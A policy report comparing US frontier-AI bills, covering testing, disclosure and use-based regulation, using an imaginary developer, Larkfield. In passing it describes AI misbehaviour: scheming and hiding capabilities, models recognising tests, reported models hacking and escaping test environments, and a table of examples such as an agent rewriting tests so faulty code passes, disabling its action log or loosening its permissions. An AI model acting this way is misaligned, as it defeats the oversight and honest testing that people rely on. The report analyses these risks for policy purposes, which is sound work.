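The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) accepts that outside testing takes time and money but considers this manageable if the testers come from research centers that the government already funds, since these have the contracts, secure facilities and staff. It proposes that they do the testing under Trump's order, where the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Under S.5616, the under secretary would similarly have written the test and the rubrics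 and then judged the results.

Self-testing is defensible as a first screen that shows officials which models need a closer look. The weakness of S.5616 was that it didn't require officials to examine a model further, even after an alarming result. Three proposals under consideration in December 2026 keep the bill's Commerce Department regulator and its power to block dangerous models, but no longer leave the testing to the developer. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, while the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organizations.

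### Why only CBRN and cyber risks?

The under secretary could not have required developers to use the test for any other risk, and the red-teaming standards had the same limit. Because of this restriction, developers would have known what to prepare for, and officials could not have blocked a model for political opinions in its output or its likely effect on jobs.

Events in 2026 strengthened the case for a clear mandate. In August, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration to complain about its case-by-case restrictions on models. Senator Warner's office (2026) called the responses to models from Anthropic and OpenAI "haphazard" and the standards behind them "opaque". *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026) asked what public process and standards the administration used to decide which models were risky enough to restrict. S.5616 would have provided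 much of what the senators wanted, with a fixed list of risks, standard rubrics, deadlines and an explanation for each prohibition.

Supporters of a narrow scope can also argue that a regulator should not block a model over a risk that nobody knows how to measure. The same argument could be made about CBRN and cyber risks, because the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found no agreed evaluation methods for those abilities or for loss of control. But CBRN and cyber tests have a fairly clear target, such as a usable weapon design or a breached computer, while a test for loss of control has to predict whether a model will act against its developer's wishes in situations the testers may not have thought of.

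The bill's largest omission was loss of control. MacKenzie wrote in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks* that the bill would guard against both "misuse and misalignment". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The bill's text supports only part of that description. Its definition of red-teaming includes a search for "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", but only those related to CBRN or cyber risks.

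In July 2026 House members unveiled a "kill switch" bill after a rogue OpenAI model carried out a hack, as Baeza Garcia reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026). The bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The cyber test in S.5616 might well have shown that such a model was skilled at hacking, but not necessarily that it would hack without being told to, because the baseline concerned what a person could do with and without a model's help. S.5616 also gave the office no power to stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally, and its cybersecurity standards were meant to prevent theft of the weights, not to contain the model.

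The bill's only provision for wider risks was a study of "unforeseen challenges and new risks", due within three years of enactment and every two years after that. If a study identified a new risk, Congress would have had to amend the law before the office could test for it.

Other laws and bills deal with loss of control without making it part of a release test. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover incidents in which a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which Representative Whitesides's office announced in 2026, would have CAISI track how far AI systems can develop their own successors. The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would allow emergency orders against models that a company uses only internally, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing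 office* explains. Governments can require incident reports and issue emergency orders before scientists agree on how to test for loss of control, and such an order could have applied to a model that Larkfield never planned to release.

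## How would the 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill have tested a model?

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S.2938) would have the Energy Department test frontier models for a wide range of dangers, including loss of control, which the Romney bill left out. The Romney bill would have had developers run the test themselves, but under S.2938 they would have to take part in the department's testing and hand over materials on request, including model weights. The department could not fail a model, so a developer that cooperated could release its model whatever the results. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the bill on September 29, 2025.

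### The testing program

The bill would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days from enactment to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Within 360 days, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight of frontier models. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

If the president had signed the bill on January 2, 2026, the program would have had to open by April 2, and the plan would have been due on December 28. If the program had opened on its deadline, the plan could have used about nine months of test results. Developers' duties would have started on enactment, so a company planning a release in February 2026 would have had to participate in a program that might not yet exist. A court would probably not have fined the company for failing to participate in that case, but the bill has no transition rule.

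The program would offer "standardized and classified" tests of how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". Standardized tests would let officials compare models from different companies. Classified tests could draw on real weapons knowledge, and testers could keep the questions secret so that a developer could not train its model to refuse those exact questions. A developer could have done that under the Romney bill. But secrecy would also prevent outside scientists from checking the method, and a developer's staff might need security clearances to find out why their model did badly.

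The program's red-teaming methods would have to match or exceed the jailbreaking techniques (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training) expected in the real world. The red teams would need expertise comparable to that of sophisticated attackers. The program would also arrange independent outside assessments and "blind" evaluations "to the extent feasible". The bill does not define "blind".

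After the tests, the developer would receive a formal report identifying the risks and safety measures the testers had evaluated. The program would also draw up containment and contingency plans, but the bill calls these "recommended", so a developer could ignore them. The bill does not require the department to publish the report or pass it to other agencies. Congress would get a summary and analysis of the results in the Secretary's plan.

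The Secretary could request materials including a model's code, training data, weights and interface, and detailed information about its design and training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, welcomed this power. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) describes the bill as requiring developers to disclose "essentially all information about the system and how it was created" before release. The Secretary could request roughly that much, but developers would have to supply materials only when asked. The bill does not require developers to announce that they are training or about to release a model, so the department would need another way to know whom to ask.

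### What counts as an adverse incident

An adverse AI incident can be a loss-of-control scenario, scheming behavior, a risk that an adversary will weaponize a system, or a threat to critical infrastructure such as the power grid. It can also be "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". An attempt at any of these also counts.

The definition of "loss-of-control scenario" has seven parts, and a system needs to meet only one. Most of them cover quite ordinary failures.

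| A system is in a loss-of-control scenario if it... | An event that would seem to qualify |
|---|---|
| Behaves contrary to its instructions or programming | A chatbot with instructions to answer in Spanish answers in English |
| Deviates from rules that its designers or operators set | A user talks a model out of a refusal |
| Alters operating rules or safety constraints without authorization | A coding agent changes a setting so that it can delete files without asking |
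| Operates beyond its intended scope | A bank's customer service bot writes a student's essay |
| Pursues goals other than the intended ones | A coding agent that should fix a bug rewrites the test so that the faulty code passes |
| Subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms | An agent turns off the log of its own actions |
| "Otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity" | An agent disables a power grid while doing an unrelated task |

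Only the last part of the definition mentions harm. A court might infer from the word "otherwise" that the first six parts also have to involve harm to humanity, but the bill does not say this. If the department read the definition literally, it would find every frontier model almost certain to cause an adverse incident, which would not help anyone tell a safe model from a dangerous one. To produce useful data, the testers would have to grade incidents by severity, which the bill allows but does not require. The broad definition would be a bigger problem if Congress later used it as a standard for release, because no current model could meet it.

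"Scheming behavior" is a narrower term for behavior by an AI system that deceives its designers or operators, for example by hiding the system's true capabilities and objectives or trying to subvert oversight or shutdown. Openly ignoring a shutdown command would be a loss-of-control scenario but arguably not scheming. A chatbot's lie to a customer would not be scheming either, unless the customer counted as an operator.

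The bill defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that meets three conditions, or that someone could easily modify to meet all three. The AI can work effectively on its own for long periods in open-ended environments. It can match or exceed human performance in most domains, so despite the name, it need not outperform people. It could also potentially change its own functions in ways that might plausibly escape human control. The definition would determine what the department had to study and advise Congress about, but it would not create any duties for developers.

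Unlike the Romney bill, S.2938 never mentions biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The pathogen problem at Larkfield, the imaginary developer, would most naturally come under weaponization, but that part of the definition concerns foreign adversaries, foreign terrorist organizations and other adversaries of the US government, so it might not cover a lone American with no political aims. The pathogen result would also count as a loss of control if a red team got the model to break Larkfield's rule against helping with pathogens. That argument would be weaker if Larkfield had never set the rule.

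The department could not test for some of the other incidents in a laboratory. A model's effect on the labor market, for example, depends on how many employers adopt it and what they use it for, which a red team can't observe before release.

### What happens to a model that tests badly

S.2938 contains no safety criteria and no government clearance process, although some news reports described it as an approval system. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* reported that the bill would prohibit a model's release "until it meets the bill's required safety criteria", with fines for each day that a product operated "without government clearance". Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* was more accurate in reporting that developers would have to submit models for testing before putting them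 on the market.

The bill would ban developers from releasing a model unless they participated in the program and supplied the materials the Secretary requested. Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no passing score and does not let the department reject a model or order changes to it.

Suppose the program is running and Larkfield plans to release its model on March 1, 2027. In January, Larkfield gives the department the model's weights at its request. The testers remove the model's refusals and find the pathogen problem. Their February report recommends that Larkfield give access only to vetted laboratories. Larkfield can lawfully ignore that advice and open the model to everyone on March 1, or even publish the weights. But a rival would break the law if it released even a harmless model while withholding training data that the Secretary had requested.

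The bill is less clear about what happens if the tests are still going on when March 1 arrives. It does not define "participate" and sets no deadline for the testers. Larkfield could argue that it was participating and was therefore free to release. The Secretary could argue that a company has not participated in an evaluation if it leaves before the end. If a court agreed with the Secretary, the department could hold up a release indefinitely, which the 90-day limit in the Romney bill was meant to prevent. The Secretary might also be able to hold up a release by requesting more and more materials. So a determined Secretary might be able to use S.2938 to veto deployment, although the bill does not provide for a veto.

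A bad report could also become evidence that Larkfield knew of the danger if someone later used the model to grow a pathogen. In the same week as S.2938, Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI developers over harm (Reason, 2025). The report could have supported such a lawsuit, though a victim's lawyers might have struggled to obtain a classified report. Officials who read it could also look for other legal powers to restrict the model. In 2026 the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model without any licensing law.

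Hawley said the bill would guarantee testing and oversight "so Congress and the American people can be better informed about potential risks", according to Nextgov. The bill provides for Congress to receive the information but does not require anyone to share it with the public.

### The plan for permanent oversight

The testing program was meant to help Congress write a more permanent law. In the plan, the Secretary would have to analyze what the tests had shown about models' potential as weapons, their ability to copy themselves, scheming, autonomous decisions and the automation of AI development. The Secretary would also have to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, propose ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically and continuously, and address how the rules could keep up with more efficient training methods. The Secretary would update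 the plan at least once a year.

The bill's most unusual request is for options to prevent or manage the development of superintelligence if it seems likely to arise, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". The bill would not authorize the government to take ownership of AI companies or their systems. That would almost certainly require another law, and the Constitution would require the government to compensate the owners. MIRI took the request as a sign that the sponsors were serious about superintelligence. It also wanted the plan to cover how the United States could be sure that developers abroad were not building superintelligence unsafely, most likely through verifiable international agreements.

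Testing first would let Congress know more when it chose permanent rules, but dangerous releases would stay lawful in the meantime, and the wait could be long. On the timetable above, Congress would have received the plan less than a week before the 119th Congress ended, leaving the next Congress to start work on a bill.

### Does the department have the staff and money?

S.2938 authorizes no money and gives the department no special hiring powers. The Romney bill provided both and allowed twice as long to open its office.

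The Energy Department's national laboratories already run some of the world's fastest supercomputers and employ weapons scientists with security clearances, who could judge whether a model's advice on a nuclear device would work. Far fewer people know how to test a model for scheming, and AI companies can usually pay them more than the department can. The bill allows for a shortage by requiring the Secretary's plan to suggest any additional funding, new office or new agency that permanent oversight might need.

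Private testers would not easily fill the gap. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government must provide independent checks at first because there is no independent private market for them yet. As a market develops, the government could gradually hand the work to private firms it had approved. That is a good reason to start with federal testers, but they would still need money. Without it, the department could meet the 90-day deadline with a few borrowed employees, and Larkfield could comply fully but still release a model that nobody had tested.

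Federal testers would not profit from a model's success, but they could come under political pressure. Informal reporting to the White House has raised doubts about the independence of the Commerce Department's testing center, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Nothing in S.2938 would protect the Energy Department's testers from similar pressure. Outside assessors could provide a check on them, but the Energy Secretary could decide that outside assessments were not feasible.

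### Would the weights be safe?

A federal collection of model weights from every leading developer would be a more valuable target for spies than any single company. S.2938 sets no security standards for the materials the department would collect and no deadline for deleting them.

In the bill's favor, the Energy Department has decades of experience guarding nuclear weapon designs, and its laboratories have classified networks with no connection to the internet. Other federal laws already exempt trade secrets from freedom of information requests and make it a crime for officials to leak them. The Secretary also would not have to collect weights, because the bill lists them among the materials that a request "may include". Testers could instead work with the weights on the developer's own computers.

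Testing without access to the weights would be safer for Larkfield but would reveal less, because the testers might never get past the model's refusals. Full access at the developer's site would probably be best, but the bill does not require it or expressly give federal staff the right to enter a company's offices.

### Are the tests reliable if models can recognize them?

Some frontier models in 2026 have shown signs of recognizing when they are being tested. A model that recognizes a test might behave better during it than in ordinary use. This is a serious problem for S.2938 because the bill asks testers to look for scheming, which includes hiding capabilities. Catching a model deceiving its operators is strong evidence of a problem, but if a red team finds no deception, the model may be honest or may have recognized the test.

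The bill's "blind" evaluations might not make a test harder for a model to recognize. In most sciences, "blind" means that the assessor does not know which product is which, and that would only reduce bias among the testers. Access to the weights would help more, because testers could study the model's internal activity or train it further to bring out abilities it had not shown. Further training works fairly well for questions such as whether the model can help grow a pathogen. It is harder to establish how a model will behave when it has real access to a company's computers and no tester is watching.

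Testing a model can also be dangerous. In her office's statement *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, complained that AI companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". A laboratory network with no internet connection would make this much less likely, which is another argument for testing at the Energy Department.

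Because the bill sets no passing score, unreliable tests would do less harm. Larkfield could still sell its model if the department wrongly found it dangerous, and a mistaken finding of safety would give Larkfield a result to advertise but not a federal approval. S.2938 would also have the department gather data before recommending standards, which suits a young science. In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology criticized OpenAI's proposal for federal rules because it listed obligations, such as outside audits, without stating what had to come first.

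### How the SAFE AI Act draft goes further

A House proposal from late 2026 would give federal testers power over releases, which S.2938 would not. Jacobs, Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah and Democrat Don Beyer of Virginia published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on November 19. They released the draft text on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. The bill is still a discussion draft, and Beyer said in November that the sponsors were seeking comments from experts.

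Hashim and colleagues reported that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Bank regulators have long done the same with examiners at the largest American banks. Evaluators at Larkfield could test the model where its weights were already stored, so the government would not need to collect weights centrally. They would also be more likely than officials in Washington to notice that the company had started training a new model. But evaluators who spend every day at a company may come to share its view of what is safe.

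The evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release. A developer's staff may give a new model access to code, computers and other models months before customers see it. If the model escapes control during that time, a test before release comes too late. MIRI criticized S.2938 for not requiring disclosure before training or internal use. The bill counts a company as a developer once it takes steps to start a training run, so the Secretary could perhaps request materials early. But the company would not have to tell anyone about the training run, and it could use the finished model internally without waiting for a test.

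The draft would also require models to meet government safety standards and let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Larkfield's pathogen result could therefore stop the release on March 1. Maloy said that developers "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. The draft puts more of the burden of proof on developers than S.2938, which does not require them to show that their models are safe.

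Hashim and colleagues wrote that under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Department's testing center could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources that go into developing them. It could also require a specified level of human oversight, in effect allowing it to ban fully automated AI research. S.2938 calls only for analysis of models' ability to automate AI development. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs said that the act would require safety frameworks and incident reports.

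The objections to government testing apply more strongly to this draft because its test results would have legal consequences. A faulty test could block a useful model or let a dangerous one through with the government's apparent approval. The draft would also require enough skilled evaluators for every major developer, whereas S.2938 could operate with one central team.

Most of the draft's provisions would take effect only after 18 months, whereas S.2938 allows 90 days to set up its program. The delay would give officials time to hire evaluators and develop tests, but Hashim and colleagues called it the draft's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but for most of the first 18 months might have to decide when to do so without any evaluators inside the companies.

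## What did bills aimed at high-stakes uses require?

The AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (S.3312) would have covered AI systems based on their use, whereas the Romney and Hawley–Blumenthal bills would have covered models based on the computing used to train them. S.3312 could therefore have applied to a small program that rejected loan applicants but not to the world's most powerful chatbot.

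One argument for regulating by use is that a simple program does as much harm as a frontier model when it wrongly denies someone a mortgage. Another is that the company deploying a system knows things its developer can't, such as how a particular power grid is wired. The weakness of this approach is that some abilities are dangerous before anyone has chosen a use for the model. For example, the model from Larkfield, the imaginary developer, could help a novice grow a pathogen as soon as its training ended.

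### High-impact and critical-impact systems

The version of S.3312 that the Senate Commerce Committee reported in December 2024 covered two groups of systems. One group, "high-impact" systems, included only those deployed specifically to decide whether people get housing, jobs, credit, education, health care, insurance or government services, or to "substantially replace" human judgment in those decisions.

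"Critical-impact" systems make or "facilitate" decisions in three other fields: the collection or analysis of people's biometric data, such as face scans, without their consent; the direct running of critical infrastructure, including electricity, transport and water; and criminal justice work by governments and their contractors. Because of the word "facilitate", software that only advised a parole board could have counted as critical-impact. Software that only advised a loan officer would probably not have been high-impact, as long as the officer still made the decision.

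A system in any of these fields counted only if it also posed a significant risk to safety or violated people's rights. A bank's credit-scoring program rarely endangers anyone's safety, so it would have counted mainly if it violated someone's rights. A bank that filed a report would therefore have come close to admitting that it was breaking the law, and a bank that thought its program was lawful could have decided it had nothing to file. The original 2023 version required only a significant risk to rights, so the committee's rewrite made this problem worse.

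### The duties, in order

The company deploying a high-impact system would have had to send the Commerce Department a transparency report before deployment and every year afterward. The report would have described the system's capabilities and intended uses, its expected costs and benefits, and how the company measured and managed the risks. The company would have had to update the report if the system's purpose or the type of data it used changed. The 2023 version of the bill also required the company to describe the testing it had done before each deployment, but the committee replaced this with a more general description of the company's methods.

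Many companies might never have filed, because Commerce would have had to treat a company as complying if it already managed risk under another federal agency's rules or guidance, as large banks generally do.

Deployers of critical-impact systems had heavier duties. At least 30 days before deploying a system or releasing it to the public, the deployer had to complete a risk assessment showing how its testing process dealt with the system's risks. It had to update the assessment at least every two years, even if only to record that nothing significant had changed. The deployer had 90 days after finishing an assessment to report on it to Commerce, so the report could arrive as late as 60 days after the system's release.

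Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce "may not prohibit" a company from releasing a system "based on the review by the Secretary of a report", or of any further information the company supplied. If officials had learned that a water-treatment system failed one safety test in five, they could have asked questions about it. To stop the system, they would have needed to show that the company had broken a rule, such as a federal testing standard.

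Those standards would have taken years to arrive. The Secretary, who would have written them with help from an advisory committee of up to 15 people, first had to complete a three-year plan, due within a year of enactment. The office of Senator John Thune, the lead sponsor, called it a five-year plan. A new standard would normally have taken effect between six months and a year after the Secretary issued it. If the president had signed the bill on January 2, 2025, a standard issued at the end of the plan might not have applied until January 2030.

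Once a standard applied, the deployer would have had to certify to the Secretary of Commerce that its system complied. It would have been barred from doing so if reasonable care would have shown that the certification was false or seriously misleading. No outsider would have had to check the system first. A deployer that later found a problem would have had to tell the Commerce Department promptly, start fixing the problem and report the details within ten days.

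When a standard covered a subject in the risk assessment, the company would no longer have had to answer the Secretary of Commerce's requests for information on that subject.

In *Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported* (2024), the Congressional Budget Office could not determine whether certification would cost companies more than $200 million, the threshold for a major mandate on the private sector, because the certification standards did not exist yet. It expected the bill's other duties to add little cost.

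### The trade-secret exemption

Deployers did not have to disclose confidential business information or anything "constituting a trade secret or other intellectual property right". The exemption applied even to reports that only Commerce would see. A utility might have argued that its system's failure rate was confidential business information. If the report gave no failure rate, an official could not have told whether the utility had left it out or never measured it.

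Developers had less protection than deployers. A developer that agreed to supply a deployer had to describe the model's training data, size and architecture, and its known or reasonably foreseeable risks. AI companies often keep model size and architecture secret, but the reported version gave an express exemption only to deployers. A utility could therefore have received Larkfield's secrets and then refused to pass them on to the Commerce Department.

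### A chatbot that ends up running a power grid

If the bill were law and Larkfield released its model as a general chatbot on March 1, it would not have to report anything to Commerce, because nobody would be using the chatbot to approve loans or run a grid. The pathogen result would not change this, because neither definition includes growing pathogens among its uses. A separate rule would require online platforms to tell users when generative AI has produced what they see, but the reported version applies it only to services that are mainly forums for users' own content, such as social networks.

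A year later Ridgeline Power, an imaginary private utility, licenses a copy of the model. It trains the copy on records of past blackouts, runs it on its own computers and lets it choose which lines to shut off when demand is too high. A bad choice could cut power to a hospital, so Ridgeline is deploying a critical-impact system. It has to assess the system at least 30 days before switching it on, report to Commerce, repeat the assessment every two years and certify the system once there is a standard.

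Larkfield still has no obligations to Commerce. It must give Ridgeline the information it needs for its assessment, which arguably includes the pathogen result, since that is a known risk of the underlying model. Ridgeline has little reason to mention pathogens in a report about power lines, so Commerce might never learn of the result.

Small changes to the arrangement would shift the duties:

- If Larkfield sold a finished grid-control product and Ridgeline did not modify it, Larkfield would be the deployer and would have to assess it. Ridgeline would be an "end user" with no duty to report.
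- If Ridgeline's copy ran on Larkfield's servers, both companies might count as deployers.
- If Ridgeline downloaded published weights without any agreement with Larkfield, Larkfield would owe it no information. Ridgeline would have to assess a model without knowing much about its training.
- If a city-owned utility adapted the model itself, nobody would have to assess the system.

The city-owned utility would have been exempt because the critical-impact duties applied only to a "nongovernmental organization". The Congressional Budget Office also found no mandates on state or local governments in the bill. A police department could have built and used its own crime-prediction system without assessing it, even though criminal justice was one of the bill's three critical fields. A private contractor running the same system for the police would have had to assess it.

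### What the Future of Life Institute wanted changed

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, criticized the 2023 version about eleven weeks before the committee approved the bill. Its *FLI Recommendations for the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2024) called that version the most comprehensive framework for high-risk AI that Congress had seen, but too weak to deal with catastrophic risks. The reported version met some of the institute's objections, though not necessarily in response to them.

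| Objection to the 2023 version | Reported version | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A "significant risk" had to be severe, intense, highly probable and long-lasting all at once | Severe, intense or long-lasting harm is enough, and so is a high probability of substantial harm | Yes |
| A company that both developed and deployed a system could escape the developer's duties | The company has both sets of duties | Yes |
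| Companies certify their own systems | They still do, but Commerce can investigate and must plan a way to determine compliance | Partly |
| The trade-secret exemption hides what Commerce needs to know | It no longer covers information merely "relating to" a secret, but still covers confidential business information | Barely |
| Developers have no duty to assess critical-impact systems | No change, unless they also deploy them | No |
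| Powerful general-purpose models are not covered as such | No change | No |
| Commerce can't block a release because of a report's contents | No change | No |
| Companies that miss a report get 15 days to comply before any penalty | No change | No |

The new definition of significant risk mattered most for infrastructure. Suppose Ridgeline's system had a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing a week-long regional blackout. Under the 2023 definition, Ridgeline could have argued that its system was exempt because the risk was not "high-probability". Under the reported version, the severity of the blackout would have been enough to make the risk significant.

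The institute wanted any general-purpose model more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, to count as critical-impact, whatever its intended use. It argued that such models can show abilities nobody trained them for, and that others may later use them in ways the developer never planned, as Ridgeline did. The change would have made Larkfield assess its chatbot before release if the bill had also extended the assessment duty to developers. But a fixed threshold at GPT-4's level would have become outdated quickly, because much cheaper models soon matched it.

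The institute objected most strongly to self-certification, arguing that the country does not rely on it for airplane safety. Aviation is a less clear-cut example than the institute suggested, because the Federal Aviation Administration lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking. But the agency still issues the certificate, and S.3312 had no equivalent step. The institute also reasonably argued that if Commerce could write standards in three years, it could design an outside check in the same time.

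Together, the institute's proposals would have extended S.3312 to frontier models and added outside certification and a power to block releases, though the institute called them "relatively minor amendments". The amended bill would have been at least as strict as the Romney bill and covered a wider range of risks.

### The AI Civil Rights Act

The AI Civil Rights Act also regulates AI according to how it is used, but it would require outside audits and is mainly about discrimination. Senator Ed Markey introduced the first version, S.5152, in September 2024 with fellow Democrat Mazie Hirono. He introduced a new version, S.3308, on December 2, 2025, with Hirono, Cory Booker, Jeff Merkley and Elizabeth Warren. Neither version had a Republican among its original sponsors. Representatives Yvette Clarke, Pramila Jayapal and Summer Lee introduced the House bill, according to *Jayapal, Markey, Clarke,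 Lee Reintroduce AI Civil Rights Act* (Office of Representative Jayapal, 2025).

The central procedure is an independent audit before deployment, required whenever the company's own check finds harm plausible. It closely matches one in a model bill that the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2023), a civil rights group, published nine months before Markey's first version.

The 2025 bill covers most of the same fields as S.3312 and adds others, such as elections. It applies even to algorithms that only help a person decide, such as software that advises a loan officer. Unlike S.3312, it would also ban developers and deployers from offering or using an algorithm in a way that discriminates, even unintentionally, unless they could justify the difference in treatment.

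Suppose Larkfield turns its model into a product that ranks job applicants. The model may have learned from past hiring records to rank men higher, so harm is plausible and Larkfield must hire an auditor. The auditor examines the training data, checks whether Larkfield tested the product on different groups of people, and recommends ways to prevent discrimination. An employer that buys the product must also evaluate its own intended use and check every year for harm that has occurred.

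Larkfield and the employer must take reasonable steps to prevent any harm the audits identify. They must also certify that the product is unlikely to discriminate and that its benefits to applicants probably outweigh the harms. They don't need approval from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). But if an auditor found that the product marked women down for no good reason, Larkfield could not honestly certify it, and selling it unchanged would probably be illegal.

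The preliminary check is the weakest point, because the company does it alone. If Larkfield decided that harm was not plausible, it would have to explain its finding to the FTC but would not need an auditor. The FTC would have two years to write rules on what companies must consider in this check.

Auditors can't have worked on the algorithm or have a financial stake in the company, although the company chooses and pays them. The 2024 version barred auditors from having any contract with the company, which, read literally, ruled out the contract for the audit. The 2025 version corrects this and also excludes auditors who can expect a financial interest later. Companies may remove trade secrets only from what the public sees, so the FTC would get the full evaluation, which Commerce would not under S.3312.

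The act also comes closer to covering general-purpose models. It applies to the developer of an algorithm that is "reasonably likely" to play a part in one of the listed decisions, even if the developer did not intend that use. Larkfield's ordinary chatbot might be covered if employers predictably used it to rank applicants. Larkfield could not knowingly offer the chatbot for a listed use that the evaluation had not considered. A customer who wanted to use it that way would have to take on the developer's duties.

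Ridgeline's grid system would also need an evaluation, because electricity is on the act's list. But the act defines harm as discrimination, coercion or a violation of constitutional rights. Because income level is a protected characteristic under the act, an auditor would check whether the system cut off poor neighborhoods first, but could ignore the risk of a region-wide blackout. S.3312 would have required Ridgeline to assess that risk. Neither bill would have required anyone to test for the pathogen problem.

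## Which bills made developers disclose, and to whom?

The disclosure bills differ in who would receive a developer's information and in what would make the developer provide it.

| Proposal | Who receives the information | Why the developer or its staff would provide it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, 2023 and 2026 | FTC and the public | FTC rules |
| RISE Act, 2025 | The public | Protection from some lawsuits |
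| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, 2025 | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | Employees choose to, and the employer may not punish them |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | The public and CAISI | Legal duty, with licensed auditors |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | The public and the Commerce Department | Legal duty, with outside auditors |

The table leaves out the risk reports under S.3312 and the model weights that the Energy Department could request under S.2938, because only officials would see them.

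### The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act

The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* (H.R.6881) would have given the FTC nine months to write disclosure rules for developers. The FTC would have decided which information went only to the agency and which appeared publicly, on the developer's website and on a central FTC page.

The bill was as much about copyright as safety. Its findings cite three copyright lawsuits, including Getty Images' case against Stability AI, and the FTC would have had to consult the Register of Copyrights. The bill listed subjects for the FTC's rules, such as the sources of a model's training data, how people labeled the data, the computing power used, the model's foreseen risks and its scores on standard tests. But the FTC would only have had to "consider" each subject, so it could have written rules about training data and left out safety tests.

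The bill would have applied to a model with more than 30,000 monthly users or 100,000 monthly outputs. A thousand people each asking four questions a day would have exceeded the output threshold. The model also had to perform very well, or be easy to modify to perform very well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A small company could therefore have spent a lot on lawyers to find out whether the bill covered it.

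Representative Don Beyer's 2026 version, H.R.8094, fixed some of these problems. Beyer, a Democrat, introduced it with Republican Mike Lawler and Democrat Sara Jacobs. The bill would give the FTC a year to write the rules and require the rules to include every subject on the list. It drops the passages on copyright. The list of risky topics on which a developer would report its model's performance now includes nuclear and radiological weapons, national security and threats to critical infrastructure.

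The bill would cover a developer whose model had more than 10 million monthly users or downloads, used more than 10^26 operations in training, or performed very well at dangerous tasks. The rewritten text still lets the FTC update a number of "monthly output instances" that the definition no longer contains.

Compliance could take fairly little extra work, because the FTC would have to let developers meet some or all of the requirements by publishing the information in a system card or model card, which leading developers already release with new models. Small businesses would get a three-month grace period and meetings with an FTC adviser.

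Neither version would require Larkfield, the imaginary developer, to test whether its model could help someone grow a pathogen. If Larkfield had found this ability in a private study, the 2026 version's rule on test performance might not cover the result, because the rule refers to "public or industry standard benchmarks". Larkfield would still have to describe the model's foreseen risks, which should include this one. However, it could redact details to protect public safety, both in what it publishes and in what it sends to the FTC, so the FTC might know no more than the public. Unlike most disclosure bills, H.R.8094 has no general exception for trade secrets.

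### The exemption for open-source models

The 2023 bill directed the FTC to consider different rules for open-source models. H.R.8094 exempts any "fully open-source model" from the FTC's rules but does not define the term. Many developers publish a model's weights but keep the training data secret. Such a model is not fully open source under the stricter definitions in common use, so Larkfield might not qualify for the exemption just by publishing its weights. A company that also released its training code and data would have a much stronger claim to it.

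The exemption makes sense if the aim is to let outsiders examine a model, because anyone with the weights, code and data can do so directly. It would also spare volunteers and university groups the paperwork. But releasing a model openly does not reveal everything that disclosure would. The training data might run to trillions of words, and an outsider would still have to pay for tests of what the model can do, even though the developer might already have the results. The exemption also covers dangerous models, even though nobody can recall weights after people have downloaded them. It would be safer to exempt open models from the rules on training data but still require their developers to publish safety results.

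### The RISE Act: publish and gain immunity

The RISE Act of 2025 (S.2081) would protect a developer from some lawsuits if it published a model card and a model specification. A model card describes how the developer trained and tested the model and where it tends to fail. A model specification sets out how the model should behave, including standing instructions that users normally can't see. The protection covers errors that occur when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the AI product to serve a client. For example, if a doctor relied on a model from a developer that met these conditions to read a scan, and the model missed a tumor, the patient could sue the doctor but not the developer.

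A developer must publish to receive this protection but is not otherwise required to. If Larkfield published nothing, it would break no law, no agency could fine it, and it would face the same lawsuits as it does today. Under H.R.8094, by contrast, the FTC could penalize Larkfield for failing to publish even if nobody was harmed.

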